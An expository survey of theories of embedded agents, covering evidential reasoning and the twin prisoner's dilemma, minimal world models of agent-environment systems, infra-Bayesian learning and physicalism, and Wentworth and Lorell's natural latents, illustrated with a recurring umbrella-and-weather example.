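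Evidential reasoning differs from causal reasoning only if the agent's policy carries information about the rest of its universe. Meulemans and colleagues measure this for each universe as

log [ w(universe) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ],

where w is the weight that the agent's beliefs give to each. For the traveller, each country has a weight of 0.5, and so do its umbrella habits and its weather taken separately. The ratio is 0.5/0.25 = 2, or one bit in logarithms to base 2. If the measure is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment apart.

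Such links may be common between agents. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, or two designers may independently reach the same solution. Meulemans and colleagues also derive the links from Occam's razor. Describing two copies of an agent takes a much shorter program than describing two unrelated agents, so a prior that gives shorter programs more weight favours universes with copies. They prove that a Solomonoff prior always gives a positive average link.

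Linking the beliefs can also improve predictions. A standard upper bound on an agent's total prediction error is minus the logarithm of the weight the agent gives to the true universe. This bound is one bit for the traveller with linked beliefs, and two bits if the traveller treats habits and weather as unrelated. The actual error may be below the bound, and Meulemans and colleagues give examples where the link makes no difference to predictions. But linked beliefs never predict worse than separate ones when the error is averaged over universes using the agent's own weights.

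### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0.

Let c be the agent's probability that the other player is a copy of it, and suppose that the move of a player who isn't a copy is unrelated to the agent's. Against a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against an unrelated player, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, whatever that player does. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when c is greater than 1/2. A causal reasoner takes the other player's move as given and defects even when c is 1.

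Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version in which the players don't know at first that they are copies and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is identical. As long as both defect, the probability of a copy is

c = α / (α + (1 − α) × m),

where m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. Take α = 0.2, and let m fall to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds (invented figures). Then c rises from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56. Both players defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. A run of mutual defection is what convinces them that they are alike. But if policies that always defect make up 0.3 of the prior, m never falls below 0.3, c never passes 0.45, and the same two players defect forever.

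So the result depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a description of two identical agents is about half as long as a description of two different agents of similar complexity.

Meulemans and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium to describe where embedded Bayesian agents end up. In a Nash equilibrium, each player asks what would happen if they alone changed their policy and everyone else's stayed fixed. In an embedded equilibrium, the players share a distribution over possible universes and use it to work out how the others' policies would differ if their own did. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but never a Nash equilibrium. A subjective embedded equilibrium requires only that each player does best by their own beliefs and that nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded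 Bayesian agents whose beliefs have a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games.

These definitions have the same problem as Emmy, the embedded agent who could not evaluate actions she was certain not to take. Twins who are certain to cooperate give defection a probability of zero. Meulemans and colleagues address this with a limit. They give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, and let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, a player who defects can expect the other to defect too, so cooperation is best. If the ε goes to "I defect and my twin cooperates" instead, the limit is the same certain cooperation, but the expected payoff of defecting is 3 for every positive ε. The joint distribution over what happens does not determine which limit to use, so the case for cooperating must rest on something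 else, such as the prior or an agreed account of how the players resemble each other.

Outside repeated games, agents must also learn what is rewarding, and the subjective equilibrium then excludes almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. This is because an agent that expects any departure from its policy to go badly never tries one, so it never learns whether it was right. Leike and Hutter's objection to AIXI's weights rests on the same reasoning.

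They also show that an agent of the older kind can learn to cooperate with its twin. Its hypotheses take actions as inputs and include an environment that copies the agent's action, like the one Joint AIXI may fail to learn. If this environment has a large enough weight, the agent comes to cooperate. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the twin's, but its behaviour is the same. Meulemans and colleagues reply that a large weight for a copying environment would be ad hoc, whereas Occam's razor justifies a large weight for a copied agent. The reply is not very convincing for this small game, because an environment that copies its input also has a very short program. The reply is stronger if the twin is one part of a complicated world, where copying would need a special rule and a second copy of the agent would not.

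### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

A joint distribution also differs from an environment in how much of the past it must track. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, compare three channels. The environment channel takes actions as inputs and gives probabilities for observations. The agent channel takes observations as inputs and gives probabilities for actions. The joint process takes no inputs and gives probabilities for both. For each channel, they group together the action-observation histories that lead to the same predictions. Each group is a state, and the states form the smallest model that predicts as well as the full history.

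The three groupings can differ greatly. In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent sees a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability, here 0.1.

Suppose someone resets the bit and then holds it repeatedly, and every reading is 1. The odds that the bit is 1 are 9:1, then 81:1, then 729:1, and they keep growing without limit. Each of these beliefs gives a slightly different probability for the next reading. A model of the environment must make predictions for any sequence of actions, including any number of holds, so it needs infinitely many states.

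The agent in the example is a controller with three modes. In the first mode it resets. In the second it holds, and if the reading is then 1 it moves to the third mode, while if the reading is 0 it returns to the first. In the third mode it holds once more, then returns to the first. Three states are enough to predict its actions from its observations.

When the two interact, the controller never holds more than twice in a row, so most beliefs about the bit never arise. The belief doesn't matter just before a reset, because the reset replaces the bit. The joint process therefore has only five states.

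| Controller's next action | Readings since the reset | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | irrelevant | irrelevant | 0.50 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| First hold | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

We can't always get the joint states by combining the states of the other two models. Baltieri and colleagues show that, under extra assumptions, the number of joint states is at most the number of environment states times the number of agent states, but here one of those numbers is infinite.

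Baltieri and colleagues can, however, derive a restricted model of the environment from the joint process. For each state and action, they divide the joint probability of the action and observation by the probability of the action, as in Wyeth and Hutter's env map. If the agent never takes the action in that state, the model outputs a failure symbol from then on. They call the model support-restricted because it covers only actions that have positive probability under the joint process.

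Two action-observation histories that give the same probabilities for the whole joint future must also give the same ratios, so every state of the restricted model, apart from the failure state, is a joint state or several joint states merged. The restricted model therefore has at most one more state than the joint model. States can merge because the division removes the frequencies of the actions. Two joint states that differ only in the probability that the agent carries an umbrella, 0.34 in one and 0.5 in the other, become one state. In the example, the restricted model has six states, while the unrestricted model of the same environment has infinitely many.

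Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact model an AI system learns from its own behaviour may describe the joint process, and that researchers studying the system's internal representations could mistake it for a model of the environment. The two kinds of model are not interchangeable for planning. Suppose a person always carries an umbrella in the rain and never in the sun. The joint process predicts their days perfectly, but the model derived from it returns the failure symbol for what would happen if they went out into the rain without an umbrella.

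## What changes when a hypothesis is a set of distributions, or is about computations?

In the theories so far, each hypothesis gives exact probabilities for what comes next, whether it covers only the environment or the agent as well. The strongest learning results require the true hypothesis to be among those the agent considers, and reflective oracles are one way to include it. In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. The theory keeps action-observation histories, but each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In a later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses are about what computer programs output and how the physical world depends on those outputs.

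### When the truth isn't on the list

An agent can use only hypotheses that it can compute, and the world is far more complex than the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. An observer watches coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, Bayes's rule gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, five of them heads, the observer gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. After fifteen flips, the observer gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next sixteen are all heads. The observer never stops making these errors, because its prior gave the true pattern a probability of zero.

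Kosoy's example, from a 2021 interview on AXRP, is a world made of an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is zero, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for the odd bits too, and these will be wrong. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, from 2022, she adds that the errors can stop the agent from learning the simple rule that the even bits are zero. Joint AIXI had a similar problem with its own actions. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are zero, so it doesn't have to give probabilities for the odd ones.

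A hypothesis that is too complex to compute can sometimes be learned. A commenter under Gelb's essay imagined a machine that labels a network of points with the size of either the largest group whose points are all connected to one another or the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can tell the rules apart by submitting a network of 50 points that are all connected to one another, which gets the label 50 under the first rule and 1 under the second. Another commenter answered that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could specify a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the real universe.

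### Infradistributions and the worst case

An infradistribution is a generalised probability distribution. The simplest kind is a closed convex set of ordinary distributions. "Convex" means any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means the set includes its boundary.

Suppose a person knows only that the chance of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Their infradistribution over the weather contains one distribution for each number in that range, and no number is more likely than another. A belief function takes a policy and returns an infradistribution over action-observation histories. For the policy of always carrying an umbrella, it returns all the distributions that give "umbrella, rain" a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6 and "umbrella, sun" the rest. The value of a policy is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. With a reward of 1 when umbrella and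 weather match, the values are:

| Policy | Expected reward if the chance of rain is p | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | p | 0.2 |
| Never carry | 1 − p | 0.4 |
| Look, then match the weather | 1 | 1 |

A person who can't look leaves the umbrella at home. Looking first is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, twice as much as when the person knew the chance of rain was exactly 0.3.

A Bayesian could instead spread their belief evenly over the range, act as if the chance of rain were 0.4, and expect 0.6 from never carrying an umbrella. The choice here is the same, but if a taxi were also available, with a reward of 0.5 in any weather, the Bayesian would walk and the infra-Bayesian would take the taxi. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Kosoy what would be lost by averaging over the set. She replied that an average is a single distribution, with guarantees only for worlds that match it. The worst-case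 value is guaranteed whichever distribution in the set is true.

Whether tossing a coin helps depends on what the modeller lets nature respond to. If the weather can't depend on the coin, a person who carries an umbrella only on heads matches the weather half the time, whatever the chance of rain, and 0.5 is better than 0.4. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, however, nature may choose a different member of the set for each action. The chance of rain can then be 0.2 when the person carries an umbrella and 0.6 when they don't, so the coin guarantees only 0.3.

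Gelb uses a betting game to show why an agent might want such caution. Two unrelated yes-no questions are each equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no", and an agent, Omega, picks which one to ask. The other player can refuse to bet, or can bet on an answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. Omega is very good at predicting both the answers and the player's bets. Bob, a Bayesian, always bets. Whatever he believes about how Omega picks, he gives one of the two answers a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it. But Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. He loses 47.5 cents a round on average, and he would foresee this only if he thought that his bet affected which answer was right. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that contains every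 way in which Omega might pick. In the worst case, either bet loses money on average, so she refuses.

A belief function can also describe a world that responds to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the set contains both predictions, taking one box is worth $0 in the worst case and taking both is worth $1,000. Kosoy and Appel add an imaginary infinite reward, called Nirvana, for any agent that does something other than what the predictor expected. The worst case then never involves a wrong prediction, so taking one box is worth $1 million, taking both is worth $1,000, and the agent takes one. They also distinguish four types of hypothesis by how the world may depend on the policy,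 and adding Nirvana converts some types into others.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Sets of distributions are enough for choosing a whole policy in advance, but they cause problems when an agent updates on an observation, as Kosoy explains on AXRP. Conditioning every distribution in the set on the observation, which is the obvious way to update, can lead the agent to abandon a good plan.

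Suppose a person believes that tomorrow it will rain with probability 0.3, and that a strike will close their office with some unknown probability c between 0 and 0.7. Otherwise it will be sunny, with probability 0.7 − c. If there is a strike, they stay at home and get a reward of 1. If not, they get 1 for carrying an umbrella in rain or leaving it behind in sun, and 0 otherwise. The night before, the expected reward of carrying the umbrella is 0.3 + c, which is 0.3 at worst. The expected reward of leaving it behind is (0.7 − c) + c = 0.7, whatever c is, so they plan to leave it.

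In the morning the person hears that there is no strike. Conditioning each distribution on this gives a chance of rain of 0.3/(1 − c), which ranges from 0.3 to 1. Carrying the umbrella now has a worst case of 0.3 and leaving it has a worst case of 0, so the person drops the plan, even though they had allowed for this news when they made it.

Kosoy and Appel avoid this by pairing each distribution with a number, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a distribution, λ scales it, and b is an amount of reward that no longer depends on anything the agent does. The pair gives a reward function f the value

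λ × E_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the average of f under μ. A general infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and its value for f is the lowest that any pair gives. After an observation, the agent deletes the possibilities that it has ruled out from μ, but adds the reward it expected from them to b. In the example, each pair keeps 0.3 for rain and 0.7 − c for sun, and its b becomes c. Carrying is still worth 0.3 and leaving is still worth 0.7, so the person sticks to the plan. When the set has only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes's. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent earlier rule, in different mathematical language.

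So the person at breakfast is reasoning about a strike they know isn't happening. Kosoy counts this kind of reasoning as an advantage in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent a million dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that considers only the future refuses to pay once it sees heads, but an agent that follows the best plan pays, and gains about half a million dollars on average.

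### What an agent can learn

The agent learns with a list of hypotheses, each of which is now a set of distributions. It needs only a hypothesis that the world satisfies, not an exact description of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* gives the example of a robot that cleans and cooks. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but a set of distributions better describes the people around it, since they may change their behaviour in response to the robot.

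The measure of success is regret. Let V be the worst-case value of the best action for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Over T rounds,

regret = T × V − expected total reward.

If the chance of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.6, V is 0.4, and the benchmark reward over 10,000 days is 4,000. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the chance also lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the narrower hypothesis has a V of 0.6, and an agent with low regret on both must average a reward of nearly 0.6 a day. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but sets a lower benchmark. If rain could have any probability from 0 to 1, V would be 0.

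This benchmark is weaker than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. If it rained on only 20% of days, never carrying an umbrella would have earned 0.8 a day, yet an agent that earned 0.4 would have no regret under the wide hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy have good reason to use the weaker benchmark, because for some problems with many steps per episode, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

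They also define a quantity that determines which lists of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, by some fixed power. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove a regret bound of roughly √T, improving on the earlier T^(2/3). At √T, when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, total regret grows only tenfold, so the average regret per round shrinks. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve √T in this setting is an open question.

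*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a simpler case, where actions don't affect later rounds. Actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, and an adversary decides whatever the equations don't determine.

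A simple version of the learner keeps a region of outcomes that it considers possible for each action. It chooses the action with the best worst case within that region, repeats it for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. The region starts small, so the learner starts out optimistic. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the block length. This version has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, and a refined one achieves about √T in polynomial time.

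No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T here, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, where that limit already applies. So for this class, replacing distributions with sets makes regret grow almost no faster with time. But there is little room to extend the efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also efficiently solve a large family of problems widely believed to have no efficient algorithm.

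Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. The lower regret is not very surprising, because the agent is designed to maximise worst-case performance. The agent also demonstrates that a computer can carry out the update rule by storing only the corner points of the set.

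### Hypotheses about computations

An infra-Bayesian agent still has fixed channels for actions and observations, and its hypotheses are about what comes through them. Kosoy argues on AXRP that this distorts the preference for simple explanations. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, so to predict what a camera shows, an agent such as AIXI also needs a "bridge rule" that translates particles into pixels. This rule can be far more complicated than the laws themselves.

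Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. It takes this hypothesis seriously because "all black" is a very short condition when stated in terms of pixels. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because describing the event in terms of particles would require picking out one camera and one towel in the whole universe.

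In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses don't describe the world from the agent's point of view. They have two ingredients:

- Γ is a set of computational universes. Each computational universe y gives an output for every program on a finite list. One of them gets everything right, and in others 7 × 9 might be 42.
- Φ is a set of physical states. Different hypotheses can use different sets, for example one with atoms and one with quantum fields.

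A physicalist hypothesis is an infradistribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. It can express, for example, that a calculator's display depends on the value of 7 × 9.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a physicalist hypothesis into an infradistribution over triples (y, α, x). The new element, α, is a set of computational universes that the physical world doesn't distinguish from one another. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) explains how to interpret α. If every member of α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe runs that computation. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

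A distribution over triples belongs to the output if it passes two tests. First, y must always be a member of α. For the second test, we apply to y any rule that replaces computational universes with others, discard the cases where the result is outside α, and then ignore α. The original hypothesis must still allow what remains, whichever rule we chose. (Kosoy and Appel use distributions whose total can be less than 1, so the remaining cases still form a valid distribution.) This means that if the physical world leaves a mathematical fact open, changing that fact shouldn't conflict with the hypothesis.

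Suppose there is only one program, which outputs either "umbrella" or "none", and the hypothesis places no restriction on which. The physical state is whether a figure in the street is carrying an umbrella. The figure carries one with probability 0.9 if the output is "umbrella" and 0.1 if it is "none". This is equivalent to the figure doing what the program outputs with probability 0.8 and tossing a fair coin to decide with probability 0.2. When the figure tosses the coin, the output has no effect on the street, so the program need not be running. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest possible probability that such a program isn't running is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the two outputs. Here that is 1 − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2.

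Ordinary probability would not work here because, as Kosoy explains, more or less every program would count as running under a single distribution. Suppose the hypothesis gives the outputs "none" and "umbrella" a probability of exactly one half each, and the physical world is an empty street that never changes. If the program weren't running, we could replace "none" with "umbrella" everywhere. But "umbrella" would then have a probability of 1, which the hypothesis doesn't allow, so the second test fails and the program counts as running although it leaves no trace. If the hypothesis allows every distribution over the two outputs, it also allows the replacement, and the program can count as not running. Kosoy concludes that we can meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program only if we don't have exact probabilities for its result. Similarly, she says that an agent can compare policies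 only if it leaves its own future behaviour open.

### Finding the agent

A physicalist agent knows its own source code, a program that takes an action-observation history and returns an action. For a given α, it can find the histories on which all members of α agree about what the program returns. These are the histories on which the universe runs the program, and the observations in them are what the agent should expect to see. If there are no such histories, the agent doesn't exist in that world and, as Kosoy says, can more or less ignore it. There may also be several incompatible histories, which correspond to copies of the agent.

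To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities where its program does what the policy prescribes on every history for which the universe runs the program. It then takes the worst case over the remaining possibilities. A loss function scores each pair of y and α, so the agent can care about things it will never observe, such as the garden of someone who has moved away, if some computation represents the garden.

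No hypothesis needs a boundary around the agent, because the agent is wherever its program is running. But Kosoy and Appel still fix the sets of possible actions and observations in advance, and they assume that the agent can trust its memory and has access to its own source code. The agent still turns histories of actions and observations into actions, as in Hutter's theory.

Kosoy and Appel also define a score for how intelligent a program is, relative to a loss function, a prior over hypotheses and a way of drawing policies at random. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the program. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the program scores 10 bits. A program that only matches the typical random policy scores about one bit, so something can barely count as an agent on this scale.

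### The monotonicity problem

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. If a triple is possible, so is the same triple with a smaller α, in which the universe runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this was that a closer look at the world might always reveal small physical details that depend on further computations.

Combined with worst-case choice, this restricts what an agent can want. Suppose an agent would prefer that no computer ran a simulation of someone in pain. It can never rule out that the simulation is running somewhere, so the worst case includes the simulation whatever the agent does. The preference therefore makes no difference to its choices. In effect, the agent's loss can only stay the same or fall as the universe runs more computations. Destroying everything is then the worst outcome, and creating another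 world can never be bad on balance. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad.

People clearly don't have such preferences, since they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy has acknowledged that this is the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote a year after publishing it that every solution she knew meant accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. She and Appel had suggested several solutions. Perhaps humans aren't perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary pressure for them to be. Perhaps an agent can never be sure that death is final, so death never quite counts as the worst case. Or perhaps we should accept the restriction on preferences.

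Ogren's reformulation removes the restriction by changing the transform, using mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. The "conservative" bridge transform starts from the triples with the largest possible α, where the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows, and adds only what is needed for consistency. An agent can now believe that a program isn't running and can try to prevent it from running.

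Ogren illustrates a drawback of this change with an example in which a program has two possible outputs and the world has only one physical state. When the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, a conclusion the agent had previously excluded. Learning more can't have this effect with the original transform. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in their first presentation and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet shown whether it does, because physicalism has no theory of learning.

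### Which branch has more theorems

Most of the recent theorems, including the regret bounds of 2025 and 2026, are about learning with sets of distributions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the sequence that Gelb's essay opens, covers models that merge many detailed states of the world into a few coarse ones. The agent stays agnostic about what happens inside each coarse state, but still has a performance guarantee in the detailed world.

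The theorems of physicalism are mainly about the bridge transform. For example, Kosoy and Appel prove that applying the original transform a second time adds nothing. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to quantum physics but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy's funding proposal for her research group with Appel, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists three main areas of work: how agents learn from regularities made of simpler parts, how they reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. Physicalism appears there only through Physicalist Superimitation, a candidate method for aligning AI. Ogren considers the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in physicalism, and the first step would be to define regret for a physicalist agent.

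## What is an agent in a theory built on random variables?

Unlike the agents in the theories covered so far, those in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* take no actions. They hold probabilistic models of the same environment, and the theory is about when one agent's concepts will translate into another's.

The theory starts from a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values of several random variables. Some of the variables are observable. Others are latent variables, which are not observed but are included in a model to explain the observable ones. For example, a doctor's model might include the latent variable "flu" to explain a fever and a cough.

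### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model has its own latent variable. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of everything observable, but their latents may be completely different. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that theories can make the same testable predictions and still have different internal structures.

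In practice, people seem to share many concepts. Small children can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they had narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Separately trained neural networks also tend to develop similar internal representations. But this evidence doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will translate, for example between an AI system and the people who want to understand it. Wentworth and Lorell look for a condition on Alice's latent that guarantees it will. If the condition holds, her latent is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers.

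### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches. The first batch is evidence about the second only because it is evidence about the bias. For someone who already knows the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, which means each latent fully explains how the observables are related.

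A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to work it out. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

In a photograph of a red bike, for example, any small patch of the frame shows the bike's colour.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. Either chunk alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about the molecules in the other. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk would also mediate, but nobody could work it out from the second chunk. A constant is trivially redundant, but it doesn't mediate because it doesn't explain why the two chunks are equally hot.

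### The translation theorem

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ can share information only through Λ. Each contains Λ′, so Λ must contain it too.

The exact case has a short proof. Fix a value of Λ. Since X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also always equal, because both are Λ′. Let p be the probability that Λ′ has some particular value, given the fixed value of Λ. The probability that both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) have that value is p because they are equal, and it is also p² because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is either 0 or 1. Knowing Λ therefore determines Λ′.

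If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, because hers is redundant and his mediates. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information. It is the largest redundant variable too, since it contains the information in all the others.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent would have to be a function of X₂ too. A latent that is a function of each observable is redundant, and Alice's already mediates, so it is natural.

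The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity.

### Measuring the error

Most of the interesting natural latents are only approximate, and the theory measures their errors in bits. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable by adding up p × log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and weather with a 0.3 chance of rain has about 0.88 bits.

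The redundancy error is the average entropy that the latent still has for someone who knows only one of the observables. There is one such error for each observable, and the theorem uses the larger. The mediation error is the average of

log₂ [ P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) / (P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)) ],

which is zero when the observables are independent given the latent. With these errors, the main theorem becomes a bound. Someone who knows the mediator has at most

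mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

bits of uncertainty left about the redundant variable.

*Natural Latents* works through an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias equally likely. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which shows whether most flips came up heads. The second batch nearly always reveals this, unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which has a probability of about 6%. Such a coin leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty and other coins leave almost none, for an average of 0.058 bits. Since the bias mediates exactly between the batches, knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

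The bias, suitably rounded, is close to a natural latent over the two batches because each batch gives almost the same estimate of it. It is far from being a natural latent over two single flips, since one flip reveals little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell prove an error bound that grows with the number of observables, so they recommend grouping many small observables into a few large ones.

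### The umbrella as two variables

Let X₁ be the weather and X₂ be whether the person carries an umbrella. If the umbrella always matched the weather, "rain" would be an exact natural latent. You could tell from either variable whether it was raining, and knowing that would give you the value of the other.

Suppose Bob's latent in this case is the type of cloud. If each type either always or never brings rain, Alice can determine "rain" from his latent, as the theorem implies. If one type only sometimes brings rain, the weather and the umbrella are still correlated given that type, so Bob's latent fails to mediate between them and the theorem doesn't apply.

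There is no exact natural latent in the original example, where the person matches the weather nine times in ten and all four combinations of weather and umbrella can occur. A redundant latent must have the same value whether we compute it from the weather or from the umbrella, so it must be constant across all four combinations. A constant mediates only if the weather and the umbrella are independent, and here they are not. They are independent for the person who chooses without looking, so that case has an exact natural latent, but it contains no information.

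For the person who looks, the candidates have these errors, in bits:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, from the weather | Redundancy error, from the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Umbrella | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A constant | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether there is both rain and an umbrella | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The 0.43 is the uncertainty about the weather, in bits, that remains for a neighbour who sees only whether there is an umbrella. If there is an umbrella, the chance of rain is 0.79, which leaves 0.73 bits. If there isn't, the chance is 0.05, which leaves 0.27 bits. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two cases, 0.34 and 0.66, gives 0.425 bits. The neighbour started with 0.881 bits of uncertainty, so the observation removed 0.456. This is the information that the two observables share, and a constant latent explains none of it.

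The last latent in the table has the smallest worst error, but 0.25 bits is still a lot for a yes-or-no variable. For "rain", the theorem's bound is almost useless, because it allows a mediator to leave 2 × 0.425 = 0.85 bits of uncertainty about rain, which had only 0.88 to begin with. Adding the two redundancy errors instead of doubling the larger one lowers the bound to 0.43. It can't go any lower, because Bob may use the umbrella as his latent.

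Longer periods give a better natural latent. The traveller from earlier is equally likely to be in a wet country, where it rains with probability 0.8, or a dry one, where it rains with probability 0.1. If days are independent given the country, the country mediates exactly between any two batches of days. One day's weather leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the country, but ten days' weather leaves about 0.02. The country is therefore very nearly a natural latent over two ten-day batches.

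### A holder of a model

The four probabilities are not enough to tell that the umbrella is somebody's choice. A barometer that showed "rain" on 90% of rainy days and 10% of sunny ones would have the same joint distribution with the weather. Mediation and redundancy are also symmetric in X₁ and X₂, so swapping the weather and the umbrella does not affect either condition.

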